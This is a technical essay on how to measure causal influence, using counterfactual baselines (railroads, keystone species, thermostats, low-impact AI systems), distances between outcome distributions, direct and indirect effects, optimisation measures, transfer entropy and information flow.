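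### Interventions that change something else

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes the intended target and also affects the outcome by another route, as a thick finger presses two keys at once. Suppose both heaters in the room with the backup heater are electric. If a technician disables the first heater by unplugging it, every day is still comfortable, so the measured loss is 0. If the technician cuts the power to the house instead, the backup heater stops too and only one day in ten is comfortable. This gives a loss of 0.9, which is the effect of losing the power supply.

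Experimenters often deal with side effects by producing them separately and subtracting the result, as surgeons do when they compare an operation with a sham operation. That fails here because cutting the power to the second heater alone has no effect on comfort while the first is still working, so the subtraction leaves 0.9 for the first heater. Sham controls give the right answer only when the two effects are additive, and the effects of losing a system and losing its backup are not.

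A finer tool would fix the technician's problem, but no tool can help when the system consists of the things the analyst wants to hold fixed. The philosopher James Woodward, who explains causation in terms of interventions, requires an intervention on $X$ to affect $Y$ only through $X$, which means leaving the other causes of $Y$ unchanged. But nobody can change total cholesterol while holding HDL and LDL fixed, because the total is made up of those two. If the rule applied strictly, total cholesterol could never cause anything, even in the version of the example where heart disease depends on the total alone. The same reasoning would rule out every committee, brain region and economy as a cause, since each is made of parts that also have effects.

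Woodward answers by distinguishing causal dependence from dependence by definition or composition. Total cholesterol depends on LDL because it includes LDL, just as the amount of money in a jar depends on the coins in it. Neither dependence is causal. Woodward therefore allows an intervention on the total to change the components, because changing the total consists of changing them. Michael Baumgartner, another philosopher, objected that this makes the whole's influence untestable. Any experiment on the whole is also an experiment on the parts, so the results would look the same if only the parts had any effect.

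I think the objection has less force for someone measuring influence than for someone asking what really causes what.

If a committee's decision and the votes that made it up both changed an outcome, the same figure can show both effects, but adding them together would count one influence twice.

### When the rest of the world would have adapted

In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel tested an assumption historians had taken for granted, that railroads drove American growth in the nineteenth century, by estimating what the country would have lost in 1890 without them. His measure, the social saving, is the difference in cost between the actual world and the world without the technology. Davis's review of the book describes how Fogel calculated it. For shipments of farm goods from the Midwest to the East and South, he compared the cost by rail with the cost by water, including cargo lost in transit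 and time lost when the canals froze, and found a saving of 0.6% of national output. For shorter hauls within regions, he estimated the value of farmland that would have gone out of use without cheap transport. With indirect costs, this came to 2.1%, bringing the total to 2.7%.

Fogel then allowed for additional canals and better roads, which reduced the loss within regions from 2.1% to 1.0% and the total loss to about 1.6%. He otherwise assumed very little adaptation. Goods still travelled between the same places, and water rates stayed the same even though canal companies might have cut them. He chose these assumptions because they exaggerated the importance of railroads, which he was arguing was small. By his estimate, Americans without railroads would have reached their actual income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March.

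Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, measured the loss through land values. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and from these each county's market access, which is roughly

$$MA_c \approx \sum_{d \neq c} \tau_{cd}^{-\theta} L_d.$$

Here $L_d$ is the population of county $d$, $\tau_{cd}$ is the cost of trading with it, and $\theta$ controls how sharply trade falls as costs rise. A railroad in one county can raise market access in counties hundreds of miles away, so market access captures effects that a comparison of places with and without tracks would miss. They estimated how land values had risen with market access, then recalculated market access for a country with no railroads. Farmland would have lost 60% of its value. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) puts the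 annual loss at 3.2% of national output. Extra canals would have recovered little of the loss.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) gives a figure almost ten times as large as Fogel's. It measures aggregate productivity, which is the value of what the economy produces minus the cost of its inputs.

| Study | World without railroads | What the study counts | Annual loss, as a share of national output |
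| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fogel | Same shipments by water and wagon, some farmland abandoned | Transport costs and land value | 2.7% |
| Fogel | The same, with more canals and better roads | Transport costs and land value | 1.6% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Trade takes the cheapest remaining routes, and people move | Land value | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | People move, but the national population stays the same | Output minus input costs | 5.5% |
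| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population falls until workers are as well off as before | Output minus input costs | 26.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The same, with Fogel's extra canals | Output minus input costs | 23.5% |

Much of the gap comes from whether a study assumes that the economy is efficient. Manufacturers in the 1860–1880 censuses spent, on average, about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of sales. If such a factory sells $100 less, it saves only $80 on inputs, and $20 of surplus is lost. In a perfectly efficient economy, that surplus wouldn't exist at the margin, because firms would have expanded until another dollar of inputs brought in only another dollar of sales. Fogel, like Donaldson and Hornbeck, assumed efficiency, so their estimates included no loss from a smaller economy beyond higher transport costs or cheaper land. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found about the same loss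 in land value as Donaldson and Hornbeck, 3.5%, and added the lost surplus to it.

In their calculation, moderate inefficiency adds up to a large loss. The average gap between what inputs produced and what they cost was 0.132 of sales. Without railroads, inputs would have fallen by 1.11 on a logarithmic scale, to about a third. Total sales were 1.6 times national output because firms sell to one another. Multiplying these three numbers gives a logarithmic fall of 0.234, or about 21%. The rest of the 26.7% fall occurs because activity would also have moved away from the counties with the largest gaps.

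This undermines Fogel's claim to have found an upper limit. He reasoned that holding the goods and routes fixed could only exaggerate the loss, since people free to adapt would do something cheaper. That holds if the people who shrink an activity bear the whole loss from shrinking it. If the activity produces a surplus for others, adaptation can make the loss larger.

The 26.7% estimate depends on an uncertain assumption about population. In the model, the country would need 66% fewer people for workers to be as well off without the railroads as with them. Hornbeck and Rotemberg can't estimate directly how many immigrants the railroads attracted, and they think the true response lies somewhere between no change and a 66% drop. If the country had lacked only its foreign-born residents and their American-born children, about a third of the population, the loss would be 14%. The calculation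 also leaves out what the missing people would have produced in Europe, so the 26.7% describes the railroads' effect on the American economy and may overstate their effect on the world's. The loss also drops to 16.5% if only manufacturing was inefficient. Fogel's 2.7% looks too low as an estimate of the whole effect, but the evidence is much too weak to justify stating any particular larger figure to a tenth of a percent.

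### When nothing would be left to measure

Comparing the world with and without a system gives full credit to every necessary condition. Without the roof, for example, the room is never comfortable, so the roof contributes 1.0 to comfort, more than the heater's 0.9. The walls, the atmosphere and the sun also contribute 1.0 each. These contributions add up to far more than the comfort there is to explain, and they can't be used to rank the necessary conditions because they are all equal.

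In some of these cases, removing the system leaves the outcome undefined rather than zero. A geneticist who disables an essential gene in mice to see how it affects coat colour may get no live mice. Recording their coats as "not brown" would make the gene look like a gene for brown fur. A room without a sun raises the same problem, because there is nobody in it to be comfortable. Scoring such cases as zero means choosing a value for an outcome that has no natural one. Woodward also allows for dependence where no intervention is possible. For example, the stability of planetary orbits depends on space having three dimensions, but nothing would count as changing that number, so he treats the dependence as explanatory but not causal.

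Ecologists face a milder version when they remove a species. In the 1960s Robert Paine cleared the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had been eating, crowded out their neighbours, and the number of species he was tracking fell from fifteen to eight. Removing the mussels or seaweeds that cover a shore would also change it a great deal, but mostly because there is so much of them. To separate the two cases, a group led by the ecologist Mary Power divided the proportional change by the species' share of the biomass:

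$$CI = \frac{t_N - t_D}{t_N} \times \frac{1}{p}.$$

$CI$ is community importance, $t_N$ is a trait of the community with the species present, $t_D$ is the same trait after the species is removed, and $p$ is the species' share of the biomass before removal. If the starfish made up 1% of the biomass, their score would be $(7/15)/0.01 \approx 47$. A tree that makes up 90% of a forest's biomass, and whose loss would wipe out the trait, scores only about 1.1.

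The index picks out species with effects out of proportion to their abundance, which is what ecologists mean by a keystone species. But it doesn't solve the problem of necessary conditions. Two essential species each score $1/p$, so the rarer one scores higher only because it is rare. Applied to a heating system, the index would rank a ten-gram fuse far above the boiler. Dividing by a small $p$ also magnifies any error in measuring $p$. If the starfish really made up 2% of the biomass, their score would be 23.

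### Agents that belong to the world they model

An agent that estimates its own influence has to imagine a world without itself, or one where it acts differently. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wanted to build AI systems with little impact on the world, proposed comparing the world given that the system is switched on with the world given that it never is. This conditions on the system being off rather than intervening to keep it off, so it works only if the reason it stays off is unrelated to anything else that affects the world. If the system would have stayed off only because its makers went bankrupt, the comparison world includes the bankruptcy. Using a rare random fault in the starting signal avoids this problem, because learning that the system is off then tells us no more than forcing it off would. But people can still adapt to the system's absence. If the engineers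 would have noticed the fault and started an identical system the next morning, the first one will seem to have hardly any impact, however much it does.

Supposing that the agent is present but acts differently causes a stranger problem. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and can prove things about its own program. It looks for a proof of what it would get from each choice. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so if the agent takes the five, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. An agent that proved this statement would take the five, which would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that such a proof exists for some agents of this kind, and an agent that finds it first will take the five.

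The interventions described so far avoid the trap by breaking a mechanism. A technician can cut the wire between the rule $X=Z$ and the heater, so nobody has to suppose that the rule gives "off" on a cold day. But this shows only the effect of cutting that wire, not what would happen if the program gave a different answer. Suppose two houses run identical thermostats. Cutting one wire on a cold day leaves one room cold, but if the *program* had given a different answer, both rooms would be cold. The program's answer to a given input is a mathematical fact, however, so supposing it to be different is like supposing that seven is even. There is no agreed way to work out what else would then be true.

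An outside observer can try to locate the agent instead of removing it. One proposal for locating an optimizer, something that pushes the world towards states that rank high on some scale, is to disturb different regions and see which disturbances spoil the result. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and a larger pattern called a glider gun keeps producing them. An analyst could flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell. If flipping certain cells stops gliders from being produced, the optimizer is in those cells. For some systems, no small region would stand out. Living things would return to any square mile of the earth that somebody cleared, so evolution has no particular location by this test.

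The test can also pick out empty space. Flipping several blank cells at once may create a glider that flies into the gun and wrecks it. The blank cells weren't part of the gun, although the gun depended on nothing hitting it. Flipping one cell at a time prevents most of these collisions, because a lone live cell in an empty area dies at the next step and a glider needs five in the right arrangement. But single flips would miss a gun with a spare beside it, because the grid would keep filling with gliders whichever gun the analyst damaged. The proposal is only a sketch, and it needs a way to distinguish a region that produces the outcome from one where a change could create something that disrupts it.

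### What the remedies cost

Naming the exact intervention removes ambiguity. "This drug, at this dose, for five years" has one effect, whereas "lower cholesterol" had several. But the result is less general, because it applies to that drug and is little guide to the next one. When Pearl argues for studying smoking as well as advertising bans, he is arguing against always giving up that generality.

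Small changes are often better defined than removal. A physicist can work out how 1% less sunlight would affect a room, even though nobody can say what the room would be like without a sun. Small changes also make it possible to rank necessary conditions, since a slightly thinner roof matters less than a slightly weaker heater. But their effects can't be used to infer the effect of the whole system. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model, doubling railroad rates lowers productivity by 8.7%, while going back to the 1880 network lowers it by only 2.6%, because the most valuable lines already existed. Extrapolating from the lines built after 1880 would badly underestimate the effect of the whole network. The error can be worse with genes, since animals with one working copy of an essential gene are often healthy, while those with none die.

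Comparing a system with a substitute keeps the setting intact, so the outcome still makes sense. The 23.5% loss with Fogel's canals in place of the railroads comes from such a comparison, and it means that canals would have made up for only 12% of what the railroads provided. However, the result depends as much on the canals as on the railroads, and the method cannot be used for the sun, which has no substitute.

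A range is the most honest answer when several interventions or kinds of adaptation are plausible, but it can be too wide to be useful. A patient can't tell from a range of 0.1 to 0.8 whether medium cholesterol carries more or less than the average risk of 0.48. Spirtes and Scheines mention assigning probabilities to the underlying variables, which would reduce the range to a single number, but that number would depend on guesses about variables the researchers may not know exist. A range also covers only the possibilities that somebody thought to include.

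Backtracking avoids impossible interventions by changing the past conditions and leaving the mechanisms alone. If a patient's total cholesterol had been medium, she would have had one of the histories that lead to medium cholesterol. If those histories occur with their usual frequencies, her chance of heart disease is 0.61. This answer is definite, but it is the same as the figure from the records of untreated people, and it would mislead a doctor choosing a drug. Backtracking can also explain how a fixed program could have given a different answer, because the program would have had a different input. But, as with the thermostat, backtracking then attributes none of the program's effects to the program.

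## Average effects and distances between outcome distributions

With a baseline chosen, an analyst still has to put a number on the gap between the two worlds. The simplest choice is the average causal effect, the difference in the expected outcome between two interventions on the same variable:

$$\text{ACE} = E[Y \mid do(X=1)] - E[Y \mid do(X=0)].$$

The expected value of an outcome that either happens or doesn't is the probability that it happens. The heater's average causal effect on comfort is therefore the chance of a comfortable day with the heater stuck on minus the chance with it stuck off, or $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If $X$ records whether the thermostat is in control, the average causal effect is the loss calculated earlier, which is 0.9 when the alternative is a heater that stays off.

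An average effect has a sign and keeps the outcome's units, such as degrees or dollars. It also doesn't depend on how often the cause occurs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lottery. Winning has a large average effect on a person's spending, but the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero, because it describes the lottery's effect on spending in general and hardly anyone wins.

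### Changes that leave the average alone

Suppose a room without a thermostat is at 14°C on half of all days and 26°C on the rest, and a thermostat that can heat and cool holds it at 20°C. The average temperature is 20°C either way, so the average causal effect is zero, even though the thermostat changes the temperature by six degrees every day. *Causal effects based on distributional distances* (Kim, Kim and Kennedy, 2018) gives the reverse case, in which a treatment spreads outcomes apart by moving half the population from 0 to 1 and the other half from 0 to −1.

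In *Semiparametric Counterfactual Density Estimation*, Kennedy, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2021) estimated how CD4 counts (a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys) would have been distributed if every patient had received combination therapy, and if every patient had received only the drug zidovudine. Their results suggest that combination therapy may have raised the counts most for high-risk patients, which a single average would not show.

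Detecting such changes requires comparing whole distributions. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten ways to measure the distance between distributions and shows that the choice among them can change the conclusion.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a list of separate outcomes,

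$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum |p - q|.$$

The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no outcome like comfort, it is the size of the change in probability. It ignores how far apart the outcomes are, so a room always at 20°C is as far from one always at 19°C as from one always at 10°C. This can be an advantage when the scale is arbitrary. Kim and colleagues use twice the total variation distance, partly because it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the outcomes.

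The Wasserstein distance does take account of how far outcomes move. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread along the scale of outcomes, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. On a single scale, the cheapest way is to match the coldest days with the coldest days, and so on up to the warmest:

$$W(P,Q) = \int_0^1 |F^{-1}(t) - G^{-1}(t)|\,dt,$$

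where $F^{-1}(t)$ is the temperature that a fraction $t$ of days fall below in one world, and $G^{-1}(t)$ is the same for the other. The result is in degrees.

The table compares a room that a thermostat holds at exactly 20°C with four possible rooms without a thermostat. The relative entropy is that of the controlled room's temperature distribution with respect to the uncontrolled room's.

| Room without the thermostat | Change in average | Total variation | Relative entropy (bits) | Wasserstein |
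| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 19°C | +1°C | 1 | Infinite | 1°C |
| Always 10°C | +10°C | 1 | Infinite | 10°C |
| 14°C or 26°C, equally often | 0°C | 1 | Infinite | 6°C |
| 20°C, but −20°C one day in 1,000 | +0.04°C | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.04°C |

Relative entropy is infinite in the first three rows because those rooms are never at exactly 20°C. Like total variation, it treats 19°C and 10°C simply as different outcomes.

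*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives extreme cases in which total variation and Wasserstein distance disagree. If an outcome is $n$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise 0, its total variation distance from a certain 0 shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while its Wasserstein distance stays at 1. If ever finer ripples are added to a smooth distribution, the Wasserstein distance from the original shrinks towards zero, while the total variation distance stays at about 0.32. Wasserstein distance is the better choice if rare disasters matter in proportion to their size, provided the outcome scale reflects how bad they are.

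Schindl and Wasserman (2026), in *Distributional Discontinuity Design*, use a version that averages the squares of the distances and then takes the square root. Writing $\tau$ for the average effect and $\Psi$ for this distance, they show that

$$\Psi^2 = \tau^2 + \text{the variance of the shift across the distribution}.$$

The distance is therefore never smaller than the size of the average effect, and the two are equal only if the treatment shifts every part of the distribution by the same amount. If a treatment keeps the mean of a bell curve the same but doubles its standard deviation from 1 to 2, the average effect is $\tau = 0$ and the distance is $\Psi = 1$. The distance doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so Schindl and Wasserman recommend also plotting the shift at each point of the distribution.

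Distances also need more care with real data because they can't be negative, so random noise tends to push an estimate above zero even when the system has no effect. Agarwal and Luedtke (2026), in *Sinkhorn Treatment Effects*, developed a test for whether two counterfactual distributions differ, using a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance. How well the test detects a difference depends on the amount of smoothing, and nobody knows the best amount in advance, so they combine evidence from several amounts.

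### The thermostat in bits

The working thermostat makes comfort certain, so its relative entropy from a baseline is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of comfort:

| Baseline | Chance of comfort | Total variation | Relative entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heater stays off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.32 |
| Heater follows a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heater switches at random with its usual frequency | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
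| Heater stays on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

With each additional bit, the probability of comfort without the thermostat halves. The baselines rank in the same order under both measures, but the largest value is 9 times the smallest in total variation and about 22 times the smallest in bits.

For systems that don't succeed every time, total variation distance and relative entropy can even rank effects in different orders. Suppose one treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from 50% to 90%, and another, for a deadlier disease, raises it from 0.1% to 20%. The first has the larger total variation distance, 0.4 against 0.2. The second has the larger relative entropy, 1.27 bits against 0.53, because survival was so unlikely without it. A health service that wants to save the most lives per patient should use the difference in survival probability.

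The relative entropy in the other direction, from the heater stuck off to the working thermostat, is infinite because a perfect thermostat leaves no uncomfortable days. It would be 8.50 bits if the thermostat failed one day in a thousand, and 17.5 bits if it failed one day in a million. In the original direction, one failure in a thousand days would only lower the figure from 3.32 to 3.31 bits. The result in the reversed direction therefore depends mostly on the failure rate, which is very hard to estimate for a reliable system.

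### Effects that cancel between cases

Comparing distributions doesn't help if the effects in different cases cancel out completely. If half the days are cold and half are mild, a heater stuck on makes only the cold days comfortable, and a heater stuck off leaves only the mild days comfortable. The chance of comfort is 0.5 either way, so the heater's average causal effect and every distance between the two distributions of comfort are zero. Yet every day, switching the heater from the thermostat's setting to the other one would make people uncomfortable. Janzing and colleagues reject the average causal effect as a measure of an arrow's strength because of a case with the same structure.

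The distances don't detect this because they are lower limits on how much individual cases change. As Gibbs and Su explain, total variation is the smallest possible share of cases with different outcomes, over all ways of pairing the cases in one distribution with those in the other. Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average gap between paired outcomes, over the same pairings. Here total variation is 0, although every case's outcome changes.

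One remedy is to measure the effect of turning the heater on separately for cold days, where it is +1, and mild days, where it is −1. Another is to compare joint distributions of weather, heater and comfort, as arrow cutting does. A third is to replace the thermostat with a fair coin. This lowers average comfort by 0.5, so the thermostat is useful even though neither fixed setting is better on average.

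Often nobody knows which cases to separate. *What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with zero average effect can still hurt a sizeable group, and derives limits on the size of that group from what is known about each person beforehand. In the thermostat example, an analyst who knew only the overall rates of comfort could say that leaving the heater on instead of off makes between 0% and 50% of days worse. Recording the weather narrows this to exactly 50%. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, defined in a later section, raise the same difficulty.

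### Direct and indirect effects

A cause's effects along different routes can also cancel out. A contraceptive pill may raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. Pregnancy is then a mediator, a variable on a path from the cause to the effect.

In an invented example, 2 in 10,000 women a year get thrombosis if they neither take the pill nor become pregnant. The pill adds 4 cases per 10,000 women, and pregnancy adds 20 per 10,000 pregnancies. The chance of pregnancy is 25% without the pill and 5% with it.

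| Pill | Chance of pregnancy | Cases per 10,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 25%, as without the pill | $2 + 0.25 \times 20 = 7$ |
| Yes | 5%, as with the pill | $6 + 0.05 \times 20 = 7$ |
| Yes | 25%, as without the pill | $6 + 0.25 \times 20 = 11$ |
| No | 5%, as with the pill | $2 + 0.05 \times 20 = 3$ |

The total effect of the pill is $7 - 7 = 0$. The natural direct effect is the effect of taking the pill if pregnancy stays as it would have been without the pill, which is $11 - 7 = +4$. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only pregnancy to what it would have been with the pill, which is $3 - 7 = -4$. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the pill when the mediator, pregnancy, is held at one value for everybody. With no pregnancies, it is $6 - 2 = +4$.

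The total effect matters to a woman with an average chance of pregnancy. A woman who can't become pregnant gets only the direct effect, so the pill increases her risk.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the pill and pregnancy don't interact. If pregnancy added 30 cases per 10,000 among women on the pill, the direct effect would be +6.5, the indirect effect −4 and the total only +0.5.

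Schamberg and colleagues define versions of the total, direct and indirect effects in bits, comparing a chosen value of the cause with its natural variation. They use relative entropy, which is never negative, so the direct and indirect effects can both be large while the total effect is zero.

### Changing outcomes and improving them

Total variation distance and relative entropy measure how much a system changes outcomes, regardless of whether anyone prefers the result. For example, a thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats only on mild days, never leaves the room comfortable. Compared with a heater controlled by a fair coin flip, it has a total variation distance of 0.5 and a relative entropy of 1 bit, the same as a working thermostat.

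Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI and decision-making, proposed a measure of optimisation that does take preferences into account. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes it as ranking the outcomes from worst to best, then taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the default would do at least as well as the system did. The working thermostat scores 3.32 bits when the default is a heater stuck off. The backwards thermostat scores 0 because it produces the worst outcome, and the default always does at least as well as that.

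One commenter on that post worried that people who knew exactly how an optimiser worked would expect it to succeed, and so would measure no optimisation. A causal baseline avoids this problem because its default probabilities describe the room with the thermostat disabled, however well the analyst understands the thermostat. Another commenter objected that pressing a button that brings about the best possible world would score far more than pressing one that delivers a taco, though both are equally easy to press. That objection seems right if the aim is to measure skill, but it matters less for measuring influence.

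Yudkowsky's measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Taking that into account requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel looked for a measure $OP(p, p_a, u)$ that combines a default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that the system achieves, and a utility function $u$. They wanted it to meet six formal conditions:

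- Small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't affect the score.
- Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't affect it either.
- A system that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- If a system behaves like A with some probability and otherwise like B, its score is the average of A's and B's scores, weighted by those probabilities. They call this convex-linearity.

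Yudkowsky's measure, for example, fails the fourth condition. A coin-controlled heater measured against another averages half a bit, because it gets 1 bit for each comfortable day and 0 for each uncomfortable one.

MacDermott and Oldenziel also had an informal condition, that the measure should reveal something that expected utility alone does not. But they proved that the six formal conditions leave only measures of the form

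$$OP = c \times \big(E_{p_a}[u] - E_p[u]\big),$$

where $c$ is a positive number that may depend on $p$ and $u$ but not on what the system achieves. Convex-linearity makes the score an average of separate scores for the outcomes. Because higher expected utility always means a higher score, those separate scores must rank every gamble as $u$ does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result of decision theory, they must then be the original utilities with a different unit and zero point. The fourth condition fixes the zero point.

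If $c$ is 1 divided by the difference in utility between comfort and discomfort, the thermostat's scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.18 and 0.1, the same as its average causal effects. MacDermott and Oldenziel consider this moderately strong evidence against finding an interesting measure that meets all six conditions, though a more subtle choice of $c$ might still reveal something.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity. It scores a system by the smallest disturbance of the default that would do at least as well:

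$$OP^{+} = \min_{p'\,:\,E_{p'}[u]\, \geq\, E_{p_a}[u]} D(p\,\|\,p').$$

If the system lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would make the achieved distribution as good as the default. Changes that don't affect utility don't affect the score. If nobody cares about the lights, a thermostat that also flashes them changes more of the world but gets the same score.

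A thermostat that works on 999 days in 1,000 scores 8.50 bits when compared with a heater stuck off. If its owner tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to use the thermostat or leave the heater off, the score drops to 0.65 bits. Convex-linearity would require 4.25 bits, halfway between 8.50 and 0.

The relative entropy is infinite for a perfect thermostat, because the only distribution as good as constant comfort gives discomfort a probability of zero, while the default includes some uncomfortable days. This happens with all four baselines, so the measure doesn't reflect that the thermostat improves far more on a heater stuck off than on one stuck on. Reversing the direction to $D(p'\,\|\,p)$ would restore the figures of 3.32 and 0.15 bits, but the reversed measure would be infinite for any system whose average result is better than anything that could happen by default.

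## Axioms for causal strength and the flow of information

Average effects and distances compare worlds in which somebody has intervened. Neuroscientists and climate scientists often have only recordings, and many of them measure influence with transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the past of one series adds to a prediction of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides:

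$$T_{X\to Y} = I(X_{\text{past}};\,Y_t \mid Y_{\text{past}}).$$

Here $I(A;B\mid C)$ is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that $A$ gives about $B$ to someone who already knows $C$.

### Two series that copy each other

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a case where transfer entropy fails to detect causal influence. Two series each take the value 0 or 1. A coin toss decides which starts at 0 and which at 1, and from then on each copies the other's previous value, so both alternate forever. Each series completely determines the other's next value, yet transfer entropy is zero in both directions because each is perfectly predictable from its own past.

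Now suppose neither series affects the other, and each flips its own previous value. The recordings look the same as before, so no measure calculated from recordings alone can distinguish the two cases. An experimenter could distinguish them by forcing one series to a new value and watching whether the other follows.

Janzing and colleagues call the example somewhat unfair, since it defeats every observational method. They repair it by letting each copy fail with a small probability, so that a long enough recording shows which series copies which. Transfer entropy still gives the wrong answer. If 1% of copies fail, it is 0.06 bits, while the mutual information between one series' value and the other's next value is 0.92 bits. If 10% fail, they are 0.21 and 0.53 bits. So transfer entropy rises as the influence gets weaker, because noise makes each series harder to predict from its own past,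 and the other series can then add more to the prediction.

### Information flow

Hydrologists track water in a river by adding dye and seeing where it turns up. Ay and Polani wanted something similar for information. Their measure, information flow, is mutual information with interventions in place of observations:

$$I(X\to Y)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid do(x))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p(y\mid do(x'))}.$$

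The analyst sets $X$ to each of its values with that value's usual frequency, $p(x)$. The fraction compares the chance of $y$ under one setting with its average chance over all settings. The flow from one series' current value to the other's next value is 1 bit for the series that copy each other and 0 for the series that flip themselves.

An analyst can also hold other variables $S$ fixed, which Ay and Polani call imposing them:

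$$I(X\to Y\mid do(S))=\sum_s p(s)\sum_x p(x\mid do(s))\sum_y p(y\mid do(x,s))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x,s))}{\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid do(s))\,p(y\mid do(x',s))}.$$

Intervening to set a variable on one of two routes from $X$ to $Y$ blocks that route, which can either reduce or increase the flow. Suppose a source sends the same random bit down two wires to a gate that outputs 1 if the bits differ. The output is always 0, so the flow from source to output is zero. If one wire is held fixed, the source's bit determines the output and the flow is 1 bit.

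In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) think transfer entropy is still useful as a measure of prediction. They compared it with information flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbours'. In their automaton, gliders travel across a repeating background. The average information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits, while two versions of transfer entropy gave 0.080 and 0.193 bits.

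Most of the difference came from the background. Each background cell is predictable from its own past, so transfer entropy there was close to zero. Information flow was high because changing a neighbour would change the cell. The gliders stood out clearly in transfer entropy but hardly at all in information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using information flow to find the causes, then using transfer entropy to study what the system computes. That seems reasonable, provided nobody takes a transfer entropy of zero as proof that one thing doesn't affect another.

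### Directed information

Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, is closely related to transfer entropy. Janzing and colleagues point out that it also conditions on the receiver's whole past and fails on the same examples.

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, gives it a causal interpretation. For a system $X$ and an outcome $Y$, the directed information from $Y$ to $X$ is the relative entropy between what one expects of $Y$ after observing $X$ and what one expects after setting $X$:

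$$I(Y\to X)=\sum_x p(x)\,D\big(P(Y\mid X=x)\,\|\,P(Y\mid do(X=x))\big).$$

If the average divergence between an outcome's distribution given an observed action and its distribution when the action is set by intervention is zero, observation alone gives the effect of an intervention. For a thermostat's heater and comfort, with cold weather on nine days in ten, this divergence is 0.47 bits. Comfort is constant in the log, but it would have probability 0.9 if the heater were stuck on and 0.1 if it were stuck off.

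The directed information measures how misleading the log is, not how strong the effect is. Bananas have no effect on the potassium-deficient woman's migraines, but the directed information is positive because she eats them on bad days. It is zero for a heater controlled by a coin flip, even though the heater has a large effect on the room.

Raginsky adds that a system has no effect on the other variables if the directed information from all of them to the system equals their mutual information with it. The thermostat is a counterexample. The directed information from the weather and comfort together to the heater is 0.47 bits, as is their mutual information with it, yet the heater affects comfort.

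The more useful result is a test for whether adjusting for other observed variables gives the effect of an intervention. The adjustment works exactly when the directed information is zero once those variables are known. *Directed Information* (2026) builds a two-step procedure on this result, first adjusting for common causes and then measuring the strength of the remaining links with conditional mutual information. In the thermostat example, adjusting for the weather would pass Raginsky's test. But the calculation needs the chance of comfort on cold days with the heater off, and the log contains no such days.

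### Five postulates

Janzing and colleagues started by listing properties that a measure of causal strength should have. They measure the strength of arrows in the causal graph, individually or in sets. Here $C_S$ is the strength of a set of arrows $S$, $C_{X\to Y}$ is the strength of a single arrow, and $PA_Y$ is the set of direct causes of $Y$.

- P0, the causal Markov condition: if $C_S=0$, the joint distribution satisfies this condition for the graph without the arrows in $S$. The condition requires each variable to be independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are known. Leaving out an arrow of zero strength shouldn't produce a graph that the data contradict.
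- P1, mutual information: if the whole graph is $X\to Y$, then $C_{X\to Y}=I(X;Y)$. All the dependence between the two variables then comes from the arrow. Janzing and colleagues considered channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of varying $X$ could produce, but preferred a measure of the influence $X$ actually has at its usual frequencies.
- P2, locality: $C_{X\to Y}$ depends only on $P(Y\mid PA_Y)$ and $P(PA_Y)$. It shouldn't matter what causes $X$, except through how $X$ varies with the other direct causes of $Y$. Otherwise the measure would include information flowing into $X$ as well as information flowing from $X$ to $Y$.
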